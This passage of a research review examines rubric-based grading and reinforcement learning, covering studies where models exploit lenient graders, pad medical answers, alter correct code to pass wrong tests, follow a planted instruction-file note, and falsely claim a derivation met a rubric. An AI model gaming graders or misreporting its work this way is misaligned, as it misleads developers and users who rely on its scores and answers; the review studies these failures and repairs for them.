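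The same doubt applies more strongly to Gallego's coding test. He gave Claude Code and Codex coding tasks in a modified Pokémon game and added a note to the file that holds the agent's standing instructions. The note, marked as private, said that an internal benchmark measured whether the agent ended every text with a question to the user. Developers use these files to tell agents how to behave, so an agent has good reason to follow what is in them.

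Claude Sonnet 4 followed the note in 75% of trials and o3 in 63%. Neither did so after rewriting the file. But Gallego ran only eight coding tasks per model, so the repair could be much less effective than these results suggest. If the true rate after the repair were 31%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases in eight tasks, since (1 − 0.31)⁸ ≈ 0.05.

The repair also dealt with a fault that is easy to see, a strange piece of code in a rubric about film reviews. It is much harder to notice that a rubric for a price report never requires the prices to be true. Gallego's loopholes were all additions, so his results don't show whether a model would add a missing criterion.

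Letting the agent rewrite the rubric also takes away the user's final say on what counts as success. To keep that say, the user could have the agent propose its changes and wait for the user's approval before it starts again.

Revising a rubric or an agent's instructions can do more good or harm than revising an essay, because the changes can affect many later tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote a model's prompt to improve its scores. The grader favored certain keywords, so the program added an instruction to begin every explanation with a block of text full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but according to Wahi the model was no more precise at identifying defects. A developer can at least read the prompt and restore the old version.

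### Correct code and wrong tests

Feedback can also be wrong. In the experiment from *Cross-Context Review*, Claude Opus 4.6 reported an average of 5.5 problems per artifact when it reviewed its work a second time in the same session, but only 1.1 of them matched a planted error. In a fresh session it reported 4.5, of which 1.4 matched. Some of the unmatched reports may have been real faults, but an agent that acted on every report would probably make many unnecessary changes.

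In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model gets wrong feedback about correct code. They took 184 programming problems, each with a few tests whose results the model could see, and swapped the expected answers of two tests. For example, a program that checks for prime numbers should answer "false" for 0 and "true" for 2, but the swapped tests required the opposite.

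A correct program always fails the two altered tests. After each attempt, the researchers showed the model one test that its program had failed and asked for a new version, up to eight times. The model had to recognise that the test contradicted the problem description and keep its program. The researchers scored the program on hidden tests, all of which were correct.

| Model | First attempt | After one revision | After eight revisions |
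|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2% | 25.5% | 25.0% |

All four models did worse after revising than on their first attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost more than a quarter of its original score, although its score kept rising with revision on problems with correct tests. GPT-5 often changed its program to satisfy a wrong test and then changed it back when given a correct one, so its score rose and fell between revisions.

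In the prime-number example, the model added a line that returns "true" for 0, with a comment saying it did so because of the feedback. A programmer reading the code would notice this immediately. But most models rarely hard-coded answers like this. More often, they changed the program so that it solved a different problem.

In one problem, a shopper can steal items while the cashier is scanning others. If scanning takes no time, he can't steal anything and has to pay the full 111. A wrong test expected 0, so the model added a rule that lets the shopper skip the checkout. The rule looks like an ordinary part of the solution, and a reader could easily miss that it contradicts the problem.

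Chen and colleagues call this behavior reward hacking, but the models may have treated the tests as correct. Programmers usually assume that a test shows what the client wants, and SWE-bench grades solutions by its tests even when those conflict with the issue's description. The best response would be to point out the contradiction and ask which is right, but the experiment scored only the programs, so a model got no credit for doing this.

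An unjustified objection can do more harm than adding a round, because later revisions may not undo the damage. The experiment was a harsh test because every objection to the correct program was wrong. A grader that is right most of the time would probably do less harm.

Training can make models more resistant to wrong tests. A version of Qwen3 8B whose training included wrong tests scored 50.5% after eight revisions, compared with 41.4% for a version trained without them. The version trained with wrong tests did slightly worse on a separate benchmark with correct tests, perhaps because it had become too reluctant to accept feedback.

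### How many revisions help

Several newer studies suggest that most of the benefit of revising comes early. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) had three small models revise programs for 50 tasks up to ten times. A separate program measured whether the code worked and how much time and memory it used. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four revisions, while each revision added about the same cost.

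They used these measurements to work out when to stop. If we ignore later rounds, another revision is worthwhile only if

value of one point × expected gain in score > cost of one revision

The score runs from 0 to 1. A revision by Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about $0.01, so if a full point is worth $1 to the user, the model should continue only while the expected gain from another revision is more than 0.01. Hammar and colleagues also kept the best version so far, so that a bad revision would not replace it.

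Both ideas depend on an accurate score. If a grader's scores rise while the essays get worse, as GPT-3.5's did, following the formula can lead the author to revise again when they should stop, and the highest-scoring version could be the most overrated one.

*Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) also found that a measure of overall quality stopped rising after about three rounds. In *RefineBench* (2025), which scores answers against checklists, most models chose to stop at around the third or fourth turn, many because they wrongly thought they had finished. Even the best model fully satisfied the checklists less than 32% of the time.

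These results fit the default of three iterations in Outcomes, but the right number depends on the task and on who judges it. For three of the four essay criteria, readers of GPT-3.5's revisions saw no lasting benefit after the first one. A program that fails one test at a time may need many more revisions.

No published study appears to have repeated the essay experiment with models from 2025 or 2026 and human ratings of each revision. The newer studies of repeated revision rely on tests, checklists or automated scores. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) asked specialists to judge revised answers, but the revisions were based on feedback from experts, so the study can't show whether a model grader would have misled the author. When the specialists preferred an answer revised from a critique, they said it needed no further work in 52% of cases, compared with 42% when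 they preferred the original. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.55).

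## Training a model on rubric scores: Scale AI's experiment

A model trained on rubric scores picks up habits that persist beyond any single task. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published an experiment in which they tracked how these habits develop from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to the next.

A better grader greatly reduced false passes but didn't make up for incomplete rubrics. When strong models compared answers without looking at the rubric, they still preferred the answers the model gave before training.

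### Two graders and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on either medical or science questions. The questions came with rubrics from *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of about 110,000 questions. Models wrote the rubric criteria, and a medical question has more than 30 on average.

During training, the model saw only the question and wrote 16 answers to it. A grader, which also had the rubric, marked each answer on every criterion. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as a strong one. With two subjects and two graders, there were four main training runs.

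In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the grader both to train their models and to evaluate them. GPT-4o-mini may look easy to game, and some of the gains they reported could come from answers that suited this grader.

The score is the weighted average described earlier, extended to negative weights:

R = (|w₁|s₁ + |w₂|s₂ + … + |wₙ|sₙ) / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and its sₖ is 1 if the fault is absent. In the earlier example of a baby with a fever, the rubric gave 8 points for advising same-day care and deducted 6 for suggesting aspirin. An answer that mentions neither gets 6 / 14 = 0.43 under this formula, just for leaving out the aspirin, compared with 0 / 8 = 0 under HealthBench's formula.

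The researchers checked the training graders by having GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 mark answers with the same rubrics and instructions. None of the three had written the answers, so they couldn't favour their own work.

### The exploitation rate

At each checkpoint, the training grader passes some criteria that it had failed at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel unanimously rejects:

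exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the newly credited criteria have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and all three panel members reject those with weights 3 and 1. The rate is (3 + 1) / (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 0.4. If one panel member accepted the criterion with weight 3, the rate would fall to 0.1, because a criterion counts against the training grader only if all three members reject it.

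The table also shows how often each grader wrongly passed a criterion before training, measured against the majority of the panel.

| Questions | Training grader | False passes before training, share of all marks | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Weak | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | Strong | 4.8% | 15–21%, no rising trend |
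| Science | Strong | 5.5% | 19–28%, no rising trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, nearly two-thirds of the new credit was for things the answers hadn't done, according to the panel. When the researchers repeated that run with larger versions of Qwen2.5, with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, that share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

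A grader's ordinary mistakes account for part of these rates. Before training, the panel gave the model about 25% of the available points on medical questions. The weak grader wrongly passed 10.3% of all the criteria it marked and wrongly failed 6.8%. It would therefore pass about 25 + 10.3 − 6.8 = 28.5% of the criteria, and 10.3 / 28.5, or 36%, of those passes would be false. The same calculation for the strong grader gives 18%.

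These figures are rough because they mix weights with simple counts and come from different sets of questions. But they suggest that the 39% at the start and the strong grader's 15–21% are close to normal error, while the climb to 65% is not. In science, the calculation gives about 44% for the weak grader, well below the 63% at the start of that run. The first measurement comes after some training, so the model may already have begun to exploit the grader.

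*Rubric Dropout* (2026), a later study, also compares a training grader with a stronger one, but it uses only the growth of the gap between them, not its size. A grader that always scores a little too high produces a constant gap.

The exploitation rate can also rise because real improvements run out. If 39 of 100 newly credited points are false early in training and 13 of 20 are false later, the rate rises from 39% to 65% even though there are fewer false points. The total score helps show whether the model is actually getting worse. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 around the middle of training, then slipped to 0.36, still higher than before training. The weak grader's own score peaked much later.

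As a check, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the two medical runs on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which uses different questions, criteria written by physicians and another grader, GPT-4.1.

| Training step | HealthBench score, weak grader | HealthBench score, strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

With the weak grader, the model's score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports 25%, but its figures work out to 19%.) With the strong grader, the model kept nearly all of its gain.

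### Three kinds of false pass

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the false passes into three types by what the grader had failed to check. One criterion in their collection requires an answer to state that plasma, the liquid part of the blood, increases more than the red cells during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The invented answers below show how a grader could make each type of error on this criterion.

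| Kind of false pass | Invented answer | Why it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion met | "During pregnancy, plasma increases more than red cells." | It doesn't mention dilution |
| Unstated content credited | "Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy because the blood is more dilute." | The grader has to infer that plasma increased more |
| A related claim or topic accepted as the exact one | "Blood volume rises in pregnancy, and many women need extra iron." | It's on the right topic but makes neither point |

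A compound criterion can also require several items, such as three symptoms, and the grader may accept two. The grader of the charging brief made a similar mistake when it accepted the right type of EVgo filing from the wrong year. A grader may credit an answer for reasons it doesn't state. For example, it may pass an answer that recommends a blood test without explaining why, even though the criterion requires both the recommendation and the reason.

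The weak grader made mistakes of the first kind despite clear instructions. The researchers had told every grader to fail a criterion if any part of it was unmet, except that an answer didn't need to cover every example after words like "such as". Better wording alone is therefore unlikely to prevent these mistakes in a model like GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each false pass, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into the three kinds. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, so it was explaining disagreements that involved its own verdicts. The categories are plausible, but no person appears to have sorted the cases independently.

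Such mistakes matter more in training than in a single evaluation because the training method compares the 16 answers to a question with each other, making those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. *MetaRubric* (2026) explains the consequence. Suppose a criterion asks for the dose of a medicine. One answer gives the dose, another says only to follow the doctor's instructions, and the grader credits both. The first answer then gains no advantage from that criterion. If the vague answer also earns a point elsewhere, training reinforces it.

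The weak and strong graders differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which weaknesses the model exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added one known weakness at a time to a grader. The altered grader gave a bonus of 0.5 to answers that contained, for example, certain words, a particular layout or praise for the answer itself. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each of four such weaknesses on two sets of questions, and it learned to exploit the weakness in six of the eight runs.

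This harmed the model's real performance. Its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1 after training on HealthBench questions with a bonus for self-praise. The same training without the bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4.

The model began to exploit the weaknesses at points ranging from step 68 to step 478, and it did so sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. This may help explain the results with GPT-4o-mini. Statements on the right topic are also more common in good answers, so the model would easily learn to exploit a weakness for them.

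### Judging with the rubric and without it

To test whether the rubric was incomplete, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers with those of the model they had trained on medical questions using the strong grader. The three panel members judged 500 pairs of answers with the rubric and again without it.

With the rubric, the three judge models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions, but without it, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. The same models judged the same answers both times, so the reversal can't come from a difference in judging ability. Excluding ties, the panel had a majority preference both times on 432 questions. On 304 of them, the majority chose the trained model's answer when judging with the rubric and the original model's answer when judging without it.

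When they judged without the rubric, the panel members also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, by 1.07 points. Factual correctness fell by 0.85 points and conciseness by 2.91. On the panel's scale, a correctness score of 5 means one or two minor errors and a 3 means three or four errors. A conciseness score of 4 means some unnecessary content or repetition, so the trained model's 2.80 is poor. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

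The strong grader still limited the drop in overall rating to 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak grader. (The 0.95 differs slightly from the table, probably because it comes from a single panel member.) But even in the science run with the strong grader, which had the best result, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

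The instructions for judging without the rubric may have exaggerated the panel's preference for the original model. The panel had to rate conciseness as one of five qualities, pay special attention to factual correctness, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but they count against the kind of answer that the training had produced. A judge told only to choose the more useful answer might have chosen the original model less often.

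The result also depends on the questions, and the reversal was much weaker on HealthBench. In the 718 conversations where the panel had a majority preference both with and without the rubric, it chose the trained model 68% of the time with the rubric and the original model 57% of the time without it. The model's HealthBench score rose by nearly half, while the panel's overall rating of its answers fell slightly, by 0.24 points.

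Mahmoud and colleagues say these smaller effects are consistent with HealthBench's better balance between rewards and penalties. That balance can't explain the ratings given without a rubric, because the model wasn't trained on HealthBench's criteria and the panel didn't see them. A more likely reason is that the trained model's answers to these questions were shorter, averaging 3,444 characters, so they contained less padding.

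### Rewarding what an answer includes

The researchers' explanation for the reversal is that rubrics mostly reward including things. They had a model classify the 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical questions. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, made up 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which penalise errors or unwanted content, made up only 8.6%. (The remainder fitted neither group.)

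| What the criterion asks for | Type | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | Presence | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | Presence | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A clear or suitable style | Presence | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | Presence | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | Presence | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
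| No false statements | Absence | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| No content of a particular unwanted kind | Absence | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Overall, the answers met 42.5% of the presence-based criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the absence-based criteria, down from 51.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers. A model can earn those points by adding a sentence about seeing a doctor to almost any answer, but the panel's rating for safety didn't improve.

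Rubrics probably have this imbalance because it's easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could be wrong, confusing or too long. The shop owner, for example, didn't think to forbid invented prices.

A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers errors that nobody foresaw, but checking every claim in an answer is much harder than finding a required sentence. The criterion is also either met or not met, so an answer with one error loses as many points as an answer with ten. The original model met only 36.2% of these general criteria, so in most cases it had already lost the points and more errors did not lower the score further. Each additional claim could still earn points under another criterion.

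The changes during training fit this account. The researchers compared answers to the same question at different checkpoints. Difficult questions have both low scores and many errors, so pooling all the questions would have made higher scores appear to go with fewer errors. When answers to a question met more presence-based criteria, they tended to be longer (correlation 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and contain more incorrect claims (0.20). Meeting more absence-based criteria had no connection with length.

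However, the share of claims that were incorrect was unrelated to whether answers met presence-based criteria (−0.01). The number of errors seems to have grown mainly because the answers made more claims, not because each claim became less reliable. A patient may still be worse off, since one false claim about a dose can do harm even if the other claims are true.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) independently found the same pattern, using the same original model and rubrics from the same collection but a newer training grader. The trained model met 15.0 percentage points more of the presence-based criteria and 3.2 points fewer of the absence-based ones. When GPT-5.4 judged answers without the rubric, it preferred the trained model's on only 3.1% of medical questions and 7.1% of HealthBench conversations. The trained model's medical answers averaged 9,195 characters, even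 longer than in Scale AI's experiment, which may be why it did so badly. In science it won 38.6% of comparisons, close to Scale AI's 37.6%.

Their study isn't a fully independent measure of quality, because they took their instructions for judging without the rubric from Mahmoud and colleagues. They tried other instructions when testing their own method, but didn't include the model trained on ordinary rubric scores in those tests.

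Ryu and colleagues also tested whether the low weight of absence-based criteria caused the problem. They had a model increase those weights, then trained again. The trained model's win rate rose from 3.1% to 8.5% on medical questions but fell from 7.1% to 6.3% on HealthBench, and its answers were almost as long as before.

This counts against the simplest explanation, that the balance of weights is the whole problem. Heavier penalties can't deter faults that none of the criteria mention, and they add little for a fault that the answer already has. The increase in penalties may also have been too small. Ryu and colleagues had much more success with a different reward that also measures how much of an answer is correct and necessary, which suggests that the missing penalties matter.

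### The self-internalization gap

A developer who trains a model with a weak grader can't tell from the grader's scores when the model stops improving, because the scores keep rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't need a better grader, the self-internalization gap. It measures how far the model has learned to answer without the rubric as it would if it could see the rubric.

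At each checkpoint, the researchers give the model a question together with its rubric and let it write an answer. They then calculate how probable the model finds that same answer in two situations: when it has the question and the rubric, and when it has only the question. The gap is the difference between the two:

gap = log-probability of the answer given the question alone − log-probability given the question and the rubric

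The result is normally negative, because the answer is more probable when the rubric is in the prompt. Suppose that before training the two values, averaged over the words of the answer, are −1.5 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, a gap of −0.9. If training raises the first value to −1.0 and leaves the second unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.4, so the model has become more likely to write such answers without the rubric. If the gap then widens to −0.5 while the grader's scores continue to rise, the model is probably learning something other than how to meet the rubric's criteria.

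The method assumes that the answers written with the rubric are good and stay good during training. The panel's scores support this. On medical questions, these answers scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the run with the weak grader, while the model never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. The original model already scored 0.75 with the rubric, so seeing the criteria raised its score far more than training did. Training is therefore useful mainly for the many questions that come without a rubric.

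In the four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). The researchers also used the gap to choose when to stop training in the medical runs with the weak grader. For the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the gap was smallest at the checkpoint where the panel's score was highest. For the 32-billion model, this method selected step 325, but the panel's score peaked at step 400.

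Stopping at the checkpoint with the smallest gap would have lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score. Relying on the weak grader, whose scores favoured the end of training, would have lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. The benefit of using the gap is therefore small in these runs, though stopping earlier would also have saved some computing.

The self-internalization gap can't detect an incomplete rubric, because it compares the model with answers written to satisfy that rubric. In both runs with the strong grader, the gap and the panel's rubric score were best near the end of training. A developer who relied on the gap would have kept training the medical model, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

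### How far the results reach

All the models in Scale AI's experiment are from the Qwen2.5 family, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate rose in all three sizes, but the researchers compared answers without the rubric only for the 7-billion-parameter model. A more capable model might learn to add correct and relevant information where this one added padding, but it might also make errors that are harder for a grader to find.

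Each setting had only one training run, probably because a run took about a day and a half on 16 expensive processors. The confidence intervals show how much the results depend on the choice of test questions, but not how much a second run might have differed. The results with the weak grader are easier to trust because they appear in both subjects and in three sizes of model. The study by Ryu and colleagues similarly supports the preference against the trained model.

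The experiment uses a panel of models as its reference throughout, and those models may make the same mistakes. To check the panel, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its marks with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in each subject. On the macro-F1 measure, where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79 and 81. The strong training grader matched them with 80 in both subjects, while the weak grader scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. When the strong grader and the panel disagree, it therefore isn't clear which is right, and some of the 15–21% counted against the strong grader may be the panel's mistakes.

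The researchers describe their exploitation rates as a conservative lower bound on what human experts would find. Requiring all three models on the panel to agree makes it harder to count a criterion as falsely passed. But the unanimous verdict scored only about 80 against the experts, so all three models may sometimes have rejected something that an expert would accept. The experts also marked answers by older GPT-4 models under other rubrics, so the comparison provides little evidence about the panel's accuracy on the long answers that appear late in training.

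*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a setting where a program can calculate the true reward for every answer, so it needs no panel. In every replication run, training with a lenient grader led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. This is good evidence that the effect isn't an artifact of the judging models, but it doesn't show how large the loss is for medical advice.

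Human experts have checked how well the panel applies criteria, but they have not checked its preference for the original model's answers. A physician who compared the two models' answers might value the extra completeness more than the panel did, or might find errors in the longer answers that all three panel members missed.

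## Repairs to the rubric and the grader: what has been tested

In Scale AI's experiment, the grader passed too much and the rubric left too much out. Researchers have since tried rewriting rubrics before training, changing them during training, and making graders quote their evidence. In their tests, the rubric changes generally improved results and stricter grading revealed inflated scores, but other models did most of the judging.

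### Attacking a rubric before training

A model-written rubric can be almost useless for telling a good answer from a bad one. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite write rubrics from the question alone, then used them to score pairs of answers from benchmarks that label the better one. On one set of reasoning problems, the better answer scored higher only 53.69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one of their examples, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

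Their method, RubricArmor, looks for such holes and closes them:

1. An attacker writes a complete answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the fault.
2. If the grader gives the answer full marks, a judge that sees neither the criteria nor the score decides whether the fault is real and serious.
3. A repairer makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this fault and similar ones.
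4. The grader marks the bad answer again. The new rubric replaces the old one only if the answer now fails a criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

The cycle runs up to seven times and stops early after three rounds in a row without a change. It resembles Scale AI's use of planted defects, except that its attacker designs each defect to get past the current criteria.

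Across nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics favoured the better answer more often than rubrics written in one go. The best competing method scored 73.97%.

| How the model wrote the rubric | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| In one go, from the question | 70.11% |
| With an attacker that described possible faults but wrote no answer | 71.69% |
| With sample answers that met the rubric and had no deliberate fault | 72.80% |
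| With the full method | 77.09% |

Asking a model to criticise its own rubric achieved little. On one set it lowered accuracy from 74.67% to 69.08%, perhaps because the model had no concrete bad answer to check, so it reported faults that didn't exist and the repairs then penalised good answers.

The model that writes the rubric also matters a lot. On JudgeBench, where the better answer is the correct one, rubrics that GLM-5.1 wrote in one go picked the right answer 85.40% of the time. Flash-Lite's rubrics reached only 73.63% after all the repairs, although they did better than GLM-5.1's on the other two benchmarks. RubricArmor requires each criterion to state the facts needed to judge it, so writing a rubric for a maths problem partly means solving the problem.

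The same model is also used as the attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer. If it lacks the information that a shop adds a delivery charge at checkout, it won't generate an attack that exploits this, and the rubric will keep the flaw. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric too.

Training three small models with RubricArmor's rubrics on 2,000 real user requests gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. The models also improved on difficult HealthBench questions, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 28.9 to 32.2 with RubricArmor's rubrics, and to 29.6 with rubrics written in a single pass.

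Yang and colleagues also cite *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a benchmark by Qin, Xie and colleagues that tests model-written rubrics with adversarial answers to impossible tasks. An answer that claims to have done an impossible task should fail, so a high score points to a fault in the rubric or the grader.

### Dropping criteria at random

Even a repaired rubric stays the same throughout training, which gives the model time to find a cheap way to satisfy it. *Rubric Dropout* makes this harder by leaving out a random share of the criteria at each training step. The reward becomes

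R = (m₁w₁s₁ + m₂w₂s₂ + … + mₙwₙsₙ) / (m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + … + mₙwₙ)

where mₖ is 1 if criterion k counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. At least three criteria always count. All 16 answers to a question face the same selection, since comparing answers marked on different criteria would be meaningless. The grader still marks the full rubric in one go, so the method costs almost nothing.

Suppose two answers each lead their group's average by 4 points before the division. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion, while the second gains 1 point on each of four. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being left out, both keep a lead of 2 points on average. But the first keeps either all 4 points or none, while the second keeps at least 1 point 15 times out of 16. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore gives training a less steady signal. The researchers offer this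 as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the grader to train Qwen3 models. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the models' answers to a different set of questions. The table shows Claude's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Subject | Criteria left out | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
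| Medicine | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. In science, the model trained with dropout still lost about 16 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without it. The best checkpoint without dropout scored 67.5%, well above the 57.4% that the model trained with dropout ended at. Finding that checkpoint requires occasional marking by a better grader, which these researchers had the resources for. Dropout seems most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training.

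Dropping too many criteria does harm. When about 60% were dropped, the medical score fell to 27.7%, slightly below the score without dropout.

Rubrics often state the same requirement twice, so the researchers also tested a version that drops similar criteria together. If two criteria both ask for a clear structure and each has a separate 50% chance of being left out, the requirement disappears only 25% of the time. Dropping them together raises this to 50%. This version scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across three model sizes and two subjects.

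Such small differences are uncertain because nearly every setting was run only once. The exceptions were two dropout settings for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, which scored 23.2% without dropout. With half the criteria left out, the model scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another, so the 3-point gain did not repeat. With block dropout, it scored 25.1% and 25.9%. The 7-point gain in science is harder to dismiss as chance, but it also comes from only one run with dropout and one without.

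Dropout can't repair an incomplete rubric. If no criterion covers invented prices, none of the random selections will either.

### Adding criteria as the model changes

A rubric can also gain new criteria during training. Online Rubrics (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) compares answers from the current model with answers from a reference model and turns the differences into new criteria. RLER, a later method by Shao and colleagues, compares all the current model's answers to the same question with one another.

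*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that these comparisons lack a dependable example of good work. The grader may turn a trivial difference into a criterion or overlook a trick that all the answers share. The older methods also add criteria without rewriting bad ones, so the rubric gets longer and may contradict itself.

In CARE, GPT-4.1 writes a reference answer before training, with the rubric in view. At each step, the grader compares this reference with the model's highest-scoring answer, where a successful trick is most likely to appear. If that answer meets the wording of a criterion but not its intent, the grader rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition. An answer that breaks a prohibition gets a total score of zero, much as it would under the hard gates Scale AI recommends. If the grader finds no trick, it turns the most important difference in quality between the two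 answers into a criterion.

For example, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only that the answer be a script. The model returned Python code. The reference was a broadcast, which showed what the user meant by "script", so the grader added a criterion that ruled out programming scripts.

On another question, about the effects of music on plants, the model got credit for "detailed examples and specific studies" without naming any, so the grader added a requirement to name at least two studies or experiments. The new criterion is clearer, but a model could still meet it by inventing two studies, as GPT-4 invented a friend called Lisa for the college essay.

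The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on InfoBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and Arena-Hard, which compares its answers with those of another model.

| Training | InfoBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 3.5 |
| Fixed rubrics | 83.3 | 5.3 |
| Online Rubrics | 80.4 | 6.8 |
| CARE | 86.7 | 10.8 |

Online Rubrics did worse than fixed rubrics on InfoBench, so changing a rubric during training doesn't always help. Li and colleagues ran this comparison, and Online Rubrics might have scored higher if its inventors had run it.

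The reference answer seems essential. In a test on the untuned version of the same model, using only the part of CARE that looks for tricks, the InfoBench score was 82.9 with a reference and 77.4 without one, compared with 81.2 for fixed rubrics. Looking for tricks without a reference therefore lowered the score.

Human annotators reviewed 200 of the grader's decisions about tricks. They agreed with 99.1% of its judgements when it had the reference, but only 67.1% when it didn't. The published figures don't show how many tricks the grader missed.

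CARE made each training step 41% longer. It also reacts slowly, because a changed rubric takes effect only when the same question comes up again, about 94 steps later. Each question appears only about three times in 300 steps, which leaves plenty of time in between for training to reinforce a way of gaming the rubric. The method needs tasks with at least one valid reference answer, which may be hard to produce for original research.

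### Answers that claim to satisfy the rubric

In October 2026, Wang, Shi and colleagues at Meta and New York University described a model that had learned to praise its own compliance. In *OPD Before RL*, they gave a large model science questions with their rubrics and asked it to write answers that would score as highly as possible. A smaller model first learned to imitate these answers, then trained on scores from a grader, Qwen3-32B.

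One task was a derivation in statistical physics. The trained model wrote that it had presented the derivation, that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric's criteria. The grader gave this answer 1.0, although the published excerpt contains no derivation. A model trained by another method wrote formulas and got 0.648.

After the model had been trained on scores for 600 steps, a search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers. The researchers had the same grader mark the flagged answers again, with instructions to give no credit for a mere claim of correctness or compliance and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion about content. They then removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading or merely told someone to provide an answer. A similar rule would have caught the table heading in the charging brief.

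| Stage | Average score of all 4,096 answers |
|---|---|
| Original marks | 0.830 |
| After regrading under the new instructions | 0.422 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

About 96% of the fall came from the regrading, before anyone checked a quotation. The grader received the warning about empty claims and the demand for quotations together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Having to look for a passage may well have made the grader more careful. Only 3,082 answers were regraded, so the average loss among them was about 0.57 points.

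The true quality of the answers could still differ from 0.404, because unflagged answers kept their original marks, which may have been too generous, and no person checked whether the stricter grader had become unfair. The collapse may also be atypical. In the study's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini marked every answer under similar strict instructions, and models with 3 and 7 billion parameters trained by the same recipe scored 0.682 and 0.815 on science questions. That comparison may have used different checkpoints.

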